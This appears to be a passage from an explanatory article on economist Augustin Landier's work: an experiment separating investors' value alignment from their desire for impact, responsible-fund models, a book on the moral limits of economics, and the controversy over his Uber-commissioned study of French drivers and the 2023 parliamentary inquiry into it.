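Some people who invest "responsibly" do not want to own companies that behave badly, a motive economists call value alignment. Others want their money to change what companies do, which economists call impact. Both groups might avoid an oil company, so it is hard to tell them apart by their portfolios. *The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025) uses an auction designed to separate the two motives.

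Each participant received $2 to bid with, and the researchers set aside another $1 for a charity the participant chose. Participants then bid for shares in three invented companies, each with a profit of between 50 cents and $1. The neutral company paid all its profit to the shareholder. The ethical company gave 10 to 50 cents of its profit to the charity. The unethical company took 10 to 50 cents from the charity and added the money to the dividend. These transfers were externalities, meaning benefits or harms to someone outside the transaction.

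After each bid, the computer drew a random price of up to $2, and participants bought the share at that price if they had bid more. Since a higher bid could not raise the price they paid, their best strategy was to bid what the share was worth to them. Only people who passed a quiz about where the money would go could take part, and 832 of 1,047 did.

In the main version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. Someone who cared only about the charity had no reason to pay extra, because any extra went to the researchers. Yet bids rose by 37 cents for each dollar the company gave. They rose by only 61 cents for each dollar of dividend, which suggests that participants were not paying full attention. After correcting for this, Bonnefon and colleagues estimated that people valued each dollar for charity at 61 cents. A share that paid 60 cents to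 its owner and 40 cents to charity was therefore worth about 84 cents to a typical participant. An earlier draft, *Do Investors Care About Corporate Externalities?* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2019), reported higher values of 70 cents for a dollar given and 90 cents for a dollar taken.

In the second version, the charity gained or lost money only if the participant bought the share. People who wanted impact should have cared more about the transfer in this version. Bids rose by 55 cents for each dollar given, compared with 37 cents in the first version, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The researchers concluded that value alignment dominated and that they had found no evidence of a desire for impact. Making the stakes five times larger did not change the results.

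They also checked whether participants were confusing a high bid with a gift to charity. Having the option to donate directly at the end did not significantly change bids, and only about a quarter of the participants who had that option donated.

The evidence that investors care about value alignment is strong, but the evidence that they don't care about impact is weaker. Bids were about 50% more sensitive when buying made a difference, and the experiment was too small to show whether this was a real effect or chance. Among college graduates, who are probably more like actual investors, the figures were 55 and 33 cents, a difference close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). Investors may well care somewhat about what their purchases change, though less than they care about what they own.

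### How a fund could change companies

If investors care mainly about what they own, a fund can attract them by buying clean companies. That may do little for the environment, because polluters can raise money elsewhere. In *Socially Responsible Finance*, Landier and Lovo (2025) asked whether a fund whose only goal is to attract as much money as possible could still make society better off.

In the 2023 version of Landier and Lovo's model, the fund first announces how much it will invest in each sector and what standards companies must meet. Investors choose between this fund and an ordinary one. Entrepreneurs decide what to produce and whether to meet the standards, and then look for capital. Because capital is hard to find, they may accept the cost of cleaner production to get the fund's money.

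The sectors where a fund can do the most good are not necessarily the cleanest, so impact and value alignment can conflict. When many investors want clean portfolios, the fund in the model buys companies in clean sectors and requires them to use low-emission suppliers from the polluting sector. A software company, for example, might have to buy its electricity from a cleaner generator. The portfolio stays clean, but polluters face pressure from their customers. Another option is to run two funds.

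Actual funds seem to do much less. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) found that socially responsible funds choose companies with lower pollution and safer workplaces but do not significantly change how those companies behave. It also found little evidence that the funds try to do so through shareholder proposals. The auction suggests a reason. If customers do not ask whether their investment changes anything, fund managers can attract their money without imposing conditions on companies.

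### The case against a purely utilitarian economics

Landier and Thesmar wrote about these questions for general readers in a book published in French in 2022 and in English, as *The Price of Our Values*, in 2025. They argue that people should face the cost of their moral choices, since money spent on one good cause is not available for another. They also want economists to admit that their usual methods leave out moral questions that economic choices raise.

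Those methods are mostly utilitarian. A utilitarian judges a policy by the total happiness it produces and counts everyone's happiness equally. Landier and Thesmar object that most people feel they owe more to their family and community than to strangers, think some rules hold whatever the consequences, and value freedom for its own sake. The book therefore criticises "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, for exploiting people's passivity while leaving them formally free to choose.

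Free trade is one of the main examples. Economists usually defend it by saying that it makes a country richer overall, so the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. In the MIT Sloan excerpt *New book explores the economic limits of a moral life*, Landier and Thesmar reply that compensation is hard to carry out and would not settle the moral questions. Compensation replaces lost income, but it doesn't make up for the way trade divides people into winners and losers, exposes them to tougher competition and disrupts ways of working that many of them care about.

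They support the argument with surveys. One question was whether people would accept a tax that raised prices by about 10% on clothes from countries with weak environmental standards or poor respect for human rights. According to MIT Sloan's *Can we afford our morals?* (2025), most respondents to another question said they would pay more for goods to protect American jobs, though the amounts varied widely. Many also preferred traffic jams and parking chaos to a congestion tax. Respondents didn't have to spend any money, so their answers are weaker evidence of what people will really pay than the auction is.

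In their 2008 research on attitudes to capitalism, Landier and Thesmar attributed much of the opposition to markets to sincere but mistaken beliefs that people correct slowly. But in the book, they accept that someone can understand the economic case for free trade and still have good reasons to reject it. They returned to the sources of pro-market opinion in a 2022 working paper, *Who is Neoliberal?*, which concerns individualism and support for market mechanisms.

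David Gordon, reviewing the book in the Mises Institute's *Truth or Consequences*, called it "valuable, though flawed". He liked the criticism of nudging. His main complaint was that Landier and Thesmar reject utilitarianism because most people do not share it, without asking whether moral claims can be true regardless of what people think. He is right that a survey showing that people put their compatriots first does not prove that they ought to. Still, an economist who advises an elected government needs a reason to override voters' values, and it helps to know what those values are.

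Neil Jordan, an editor at the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, was more favourable in *‘The Price of our Values’ by Augustin Landier and David Thesmar*. He thought the subtitle, *The Economic Limits of Moral Life*, was arguably the wrong way round, because the book says more about the moral limits of economics. He also found the chapter on justice too crowded, and noted that the book does not explain how to reach agreement when values conflict. That is a serious gap for policy, because a minister who accepts that both cheap clothes and textile workers' communities matter still has to decide how high the tariff should be.

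## Digital platforms, the Uber study and artificial intelligence

Landier's early columns on digital technology dealt with prediction markets and open data, subjects close to those of *La Société translucide*. On 3 March 2010, Landier, Thesmar and the essayist Mathieu Laine published "Les marchés prédictifs, une innovation intelligente" ("Prediction markets, an intelligent innovation") in Le Monde. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays €1 if a candidate wins trades at 60 cents, the traders as a group put the candidate's chances at roughly 60%.

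According to Landier's own list of his press articles, he and Thesmar published "Apple et le nouveau pétrole" ("Apple and the new oil") in April 2011. A column in June 2011 linked access to public data with Mediator, a diabetes drug that France had taken off the market because it damaged heart valves. In March 2014 the pair wrote about the challenges of the intangible economy, in which a company's value lies more in software, brands and data than in factories.

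### The fourth mobile licence

Landier and Thesmar wrote two public studies for paying companies, the first for Iliad, which owns the phone operator Free. Free entered the French mobile market in 2012. Cheaper phone plans threaten jobs at existing operators but leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere. Landier and Thesmar expected a net gain of 16,000 to 30,000 jobs, while the economist Bruno Deffains predicted a loss of 50,000. That December, Landier and Thesmar argued that Free's competitors would eventually have announced job cuts anyway.

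Both job forecasts left out most of what matters in judging the licence. A later cost-benefit analysis estimated that consumers gained about €1.2 billion a year, producers lost slightly more, and the public finances lost about €0.4 billion. On those figures, the licence mainly moved money from phone companies and the state to phone users. Whether that was a good thing depends on how much weight one gives the operators' losses.

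### A note for the prime minister's economists

Landier's main policy paper on digital technology was a note for the CAE, written with Nicolas Colin of the start-up backer TheFamily, Pierre Mohnen of Maastricht University and Anne Perrot of the consultancy Mapp. *Économie numérique*, the CAE's press release of 22 October 2015, called it pointless to try to define a "digital sector", because the whole economy was becoming digital.

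In *The Digital Economy* (2015), Colin, Landier and colleagues argued that digital markets tend towards concentration, partly because network effects make a service more useful as more people join it. They added that innovation can threaten a dominant company at any time, and called worries about employment legitimate.

They thought existing competition law could deal with companies that abuse a dominant position, but that such abuse had become harder to diagnose. A platform serves several groups of customers at once, so a low price for one group may be little evidence of how the platform treats another. Platforms also hold large amounts of data that officials may not know how to analyse. The note therefore recommended giving the French competition authority expertise in data analysis.

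When the note came out, Landier had been in contact with one such platform, Uber, for eighteen months.

### Who drove for Uber

Uber's app connects passengers with private-hire drivers. In 2015, these drivers and French taxi drivers were in open conflict, with occasional fights at stations and airports. In March 2016, Landier, Thesmar and Daniel Szomoru, an Uber data scientist, published an Uber-commissioned study of the drivers who used the app.

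The study drew much more attention after July 2022, when newspapers began reporting on the Uber Files, some 124,000 internal documents that Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, leaked to the Guardian. Thesmar testified under oath before the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), a parliamentary inquiry, on 30 March 2023. Landier testified on 6 April.

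The economists combined three kinds of data. Uber supplied anonymised records of trips and receipts for drivers who were active on UberX, its standard service, in 2015. A polling company questioned drivers about their background and plans. Official statistics from INSEE allowed a comparison with the rest of the population. The Assemblée nationale's inquiry report summarises the main results:

- A quarter of the drivers had been unemployed before they started.
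- Nearly half worked more than 30 hours a week, and 71% earned most of their income through Uber.
- Drivers differed widely in how much they took in per hour, and those who took in less were more likely to leave.

Landier and Thesmar thought the last result showed an advantage of platforms. An app lets people find out whether driving suits them without buying a taxi licence, which is too expensive for someone who only wants to try the job. Thesmar told the inquiry that this agreed with his earlier research on a reform for unemployed people.

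The study also presented Uber as a way out of unemployment, but the evidence for this is thinner. Thesmar testified that people of the drivers' age and education had an unemployment rate of 12%, only two points above that of the general population. The finding that a quarter of drivers had been unemployed is more striking, but many people starting any new job were previously out of work. To show that Uber was unusual, the study would have needed to compare its drivers with other new recruits.

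The drivers' level of education is also unclear. The inquiry report's summary describes them as better educated than the average French worker, while Thesmar said most had no qualification above the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. Only about 10% of the 7,000 drivers approached answered the survey. Thesmar called this a normal response rate, which is fair, but satisfied drivers may have been more likely to reply.

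### "Twice the minimum wage"

The study put drivers' average hourly income at €19.90, with a standard deviation of €4. This was 2.06 times the SMIC, the French minimum wage, which was then €9.67 an hour before deductions. The claim that Uber drivers earned twice the minimum wage became associated with the study.

The €19.90 an hour was gross receipts, after Uber's commission but before the driver had paid for the car, fuel, insurance, social charges and tax, whereas an employee on the SMIC does not have to provide a car. A driver who worked 150 hours a month at the average rate would receive €2,985. If the car, fuel and insurance cost €1,000, and tax took another €746 at the 25% rate Thesmar mentioned for drivers with the simplified self-employed status, the driver would keep €1,239, or €8.26 an hour. The €1,000 is only an illustration, but no plausible figure would leave the driver with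 twice the SMIC.

Both economists agreed with this when they testified. Benjamin Haddad, who chaired the inquiry, opened Thesmar's hearing by attributing the claim to the study, and Thesmar later protested that he and Landier had never written it. He said they had told readers in the text to subtract fuel, wear on the car and other costs. He did not know whether average pay after costs was above the SMIC, and said they would never have estimated it because it was too difficult. Landier told the Assemblée nationale that they had explained on page 14 how they calculated receipts, and that they had never made the comparison with the SMIC.

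Danielle Simonnet, the left-wing deputy who wrote the inquiry report, thought the study was far from clear. The sentence she quoted uses the term *revenu horaire* for the €19.90 figure, and *revenu* is the ordinary French word for income. The study did mention costs, so the charge that it hid them is too strong. But it was easy to misread because it gave one figure for earnings and no estimate of the costs to deduct.

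On 3 March 2016 the Financial Times described Uber as a route out of the *banlieues*, the poor suburbs of French cities. According to The Nation's *The Best Economists Uber Could Buy*, the newspaper mentioned neither Uber's sponsorship nor that the income figures left out drivers' costs. The Nation also criticised a 2015 study of American drivers, by the Princeton economist Alan Krueger and Uber economist Jonathan Hall, for leaving out drivers' costs.

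### How the study came about

Some accounts date the deal to 2014 and others to late 2015. The inquiry report, which draws partly on emails Adrien Sénécat reported in Le Monde, allows a more exact chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Landier meets Jean-François Guichard, an outside lobbyist, and then Uber's director for Europe |
| January 2015 | Landier signs a confidentiality agreement with Uber |
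| February 2015 | Landier emails Uber about the themes and message of a possible study |
| 22 October 2015 | The CAE publishes its note on the digital economy |
| 3 November 2015 | Uber and the economists sign the contract |
| 20 December 2015 | Landier recommends platforms such as Uber in the Journal du dimanche |
| March 2016 | The study appears |

Landier's contacts with Uber overlapped with his work for the CAE, although the contract came twelve days after the note. Simonnet told Thesmar that the note did not disclose these contacts. He replied that Landier had probably finished it before anyone suggested a study for Uber, but that she should ask Landier. She did not ask Landier the following week. Nothing in the inquiry report shows that Uber influenced the note. Still, a member of a public council who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a platform company should tell readers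 so when he writes about platforms.

In an email of 10 February 2015, Landier wrote that the report could be "actionable for direct PR" to prove Uber's positive economic role. His proposed themes included that Uber created good jobs, that drivers were better paid than they would otherwise be, and that taxi drivers were not suffering so badly. On 28 February, a second email, signed "Augustin et David", set out a key message that these jobs were flexible, paid well and brought a stable income. Days later, a member of Uber's public affairs team wrote that the company badly lacked academic evidence for its arguments in France.

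Landier told the inquiry that the study began with a hunch that Uber's drivers were often young people from poor suburbs with little access to good jobs. All researchers start with hunches, and the contract matters more here because it let Uber decide whether to publish the results, as Landier explained at the hearing and in a reply printed by Le Monde. If the study had embarrassed the company, the public would probably never have seen it. The study also could not test the most important part of the message, that drivers were better paid than they would otherwise have been. That would have required estimates of their income after costs and of what they would have earned elsewhere.

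The economists' accounts of their dealings with Uber do not fully match the emails. Landier testified that he knew Uber's chief economist, that they had discussed an academic partnership without success, and that contact resumed around the time Thesmar moved to Berkeley in October 2015. He did not mention the lobbyist who had arranged the first meetings. In his reply to Le Monde, he acknowledged dealing with Uber executives from 2014, said he had never hidden his support for the company's arrival in France, and denied that he had contradicted his testimony.

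Thesmar's testimony is harder to reconcile with the emails. He said that his own contacts began in September or October 2015 and that he and Landier never talked to Uber's public relations staff. Yet the February emails went out in his name too, and lobbyists and a public relations manager took part in the exchange. Later in the same hearing, he said Uber's public relations team had asked the two economists to present the study to decision-makers and to hold an academic conference on it. He said they refused the conference because the work was not academic. Landier likewise said they had turned down several requests that amounted to lobbying, and both men said the contract did not oblige them to promote the study.

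The December newspaper item is harder to defend. The Journal du dimanche asked five people for ideas on reducing unemployment, and Landier suggested developing digital platforms, "like Uber's". An Uber employee told a colleague that he had put Landier forward as an expert. The article did not mention that Landier was working for Uber. The newspaper may be at fault, since the inquiry report does not establish what Landier told it. Simonnet did not ask Landier about the item at the hearing, and his reply to Le Monde does not address it.

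### Selected data and missing drivers

MacGann made the most serious allegation about the study's content, telling the inquiry that Uber carefully selected the data it gave economists so that the results matched what it had ordered. Landier answered that he had no reason to think anyone had tampered with the data. He said that he and Thesmar had checked the distribution of the figures, which looked natural, and that Uber would have taken a great risk by supplying false ones.

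That answers a charge of falsification, but MacGann was talking about selection. Genuine records can mislead if some drivers are missing, even when the distribution looks natural. However, MacGann did not specify what Uber had left out of this study, and Landier complained, with some justice, that the accusation was too vague to answer.

Simonnet's more specific complaint was that the data excluded drivers who had already left the app. Thesmar confirmed that anyone who had stopped in 2013 or 2014 was missing, because he and Landier had asked for records from 2015. He did not know whether including them would have changed the results. The data did include drivers who left during 2015, and the study analysed their departures. Haddad doubted that the earlier drivers mattered, since nobody expects a company's average wage to include people who have resigned.

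Haddad is right if the question is what current drivers take in, but someone deciding whether to start driving needs a different figure. Suppose 100 people start, half taking in €24 an hour and half €16, for an average of €20. If 40 of the lower group quit, the average for the remaining 60 rises to €22.67, although nobody is taking in more. The study found that weaker earners tend to leave, which suggests an upward bias of this kind. The size of the bias is unknown because outside researchers have never had the data.

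### The fee, the secrecy and the first page

Uber paid €100,000 for the study, and Times Higher Education reported in July 2022 that the company used it in a wider public relations campaign against tighter regulation in France and Germany. The economist Charles Wyplosz considered the fee at the extreme limit of what companies usually offer, especially for such a simple study. Thesmar replied that it was an ordinary consulting rate. He and Landier had each received €50,000 for an estimated ten full days of work, or about €600 an hour before tax. The consultant Nicolas Bouzou charged Uber €10,000 for a study published two months earlier, which used much less of the company's data.

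Uber's data was secret, so nobody else could check the findings. This is a bigger problem than the size of the fee, which is weak evidence about whether they are true. In 2020, seventy researchers who study low-paid and casual work published an open letter criticising the study for this secrecy. Thesmar said he had not read the letter, and pointed out that INSEE also restricts access to detailed records to protect people's privacy. But a researcher who doubts a result based on INSEE data can apply to a committee for access, which nobody could do for Uber's data.

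Landier conceded more, saying that confidentiality limits the value of such studies and was the reason he and his co-authors had not submitted this one to a journal. He favoured public data, in line with his 2010 book. He suggested that when new technology may lead to a change in regulation, a consortium of researchers could have access to the companies' data, which would have met most of the objections to his own study.

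Both men relied heavily on disclosure. The first page stated that Uber had commissioned the work, and Thesmar said he had reminded every journalist he spoke to. Simonnet replied that the statement was only a note at the bottom of a page that also carried the names of the authors' universities. She doubted that the public could tell professors' research from their consulting. The Financial Times coverage supports her, because its readers saw the findings without the note.

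Thesmar told the inquiry that the study's conclusions were not presented as objective but that its content was correct. Landier said its purpose was to help Uber present its contribution to the economy as well as possible. It was not a full account of costs and benefits and left out traffic congestion, for example. He also warned that researchers who avoid companies for fear of suspicion may lose touch with what they study. Simonnet accepted that the economists had done nothing illegal. In her report, she nevertheless condemned them for blurring the line between academic work and consulting, and recommended stricter transparency rules for academics who take paid work.

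The study is best read as a well-informed argument for one side. It gives useful information about who the drivers were and how much they worked, but much weaker evidence about whether Uber was good for them.

### Artificial intelligence

By the time of the hearing, Landier no longer worked much on platforms. Asked about the future, he said that France had built its welfare system around salaried employment and had to make it work for the self-employed too. For example, he said, the lack of a permanent contract should not make it hard for drivers to rent a home or get a loan.

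More recently, Landier and Thesmar (2026) talked to L'Express about the effects of AI on labour and capital. The conversation, *Beaucoup de salariés vont devenir des managers d'agents IA*, was published on 5 March as part of a monthly discussion of the news. The headline is a prediction that many employees will become managers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The headline alone doesn't show how many such managers companies would need, or how the gains would be divided between them and the owners of the technology.
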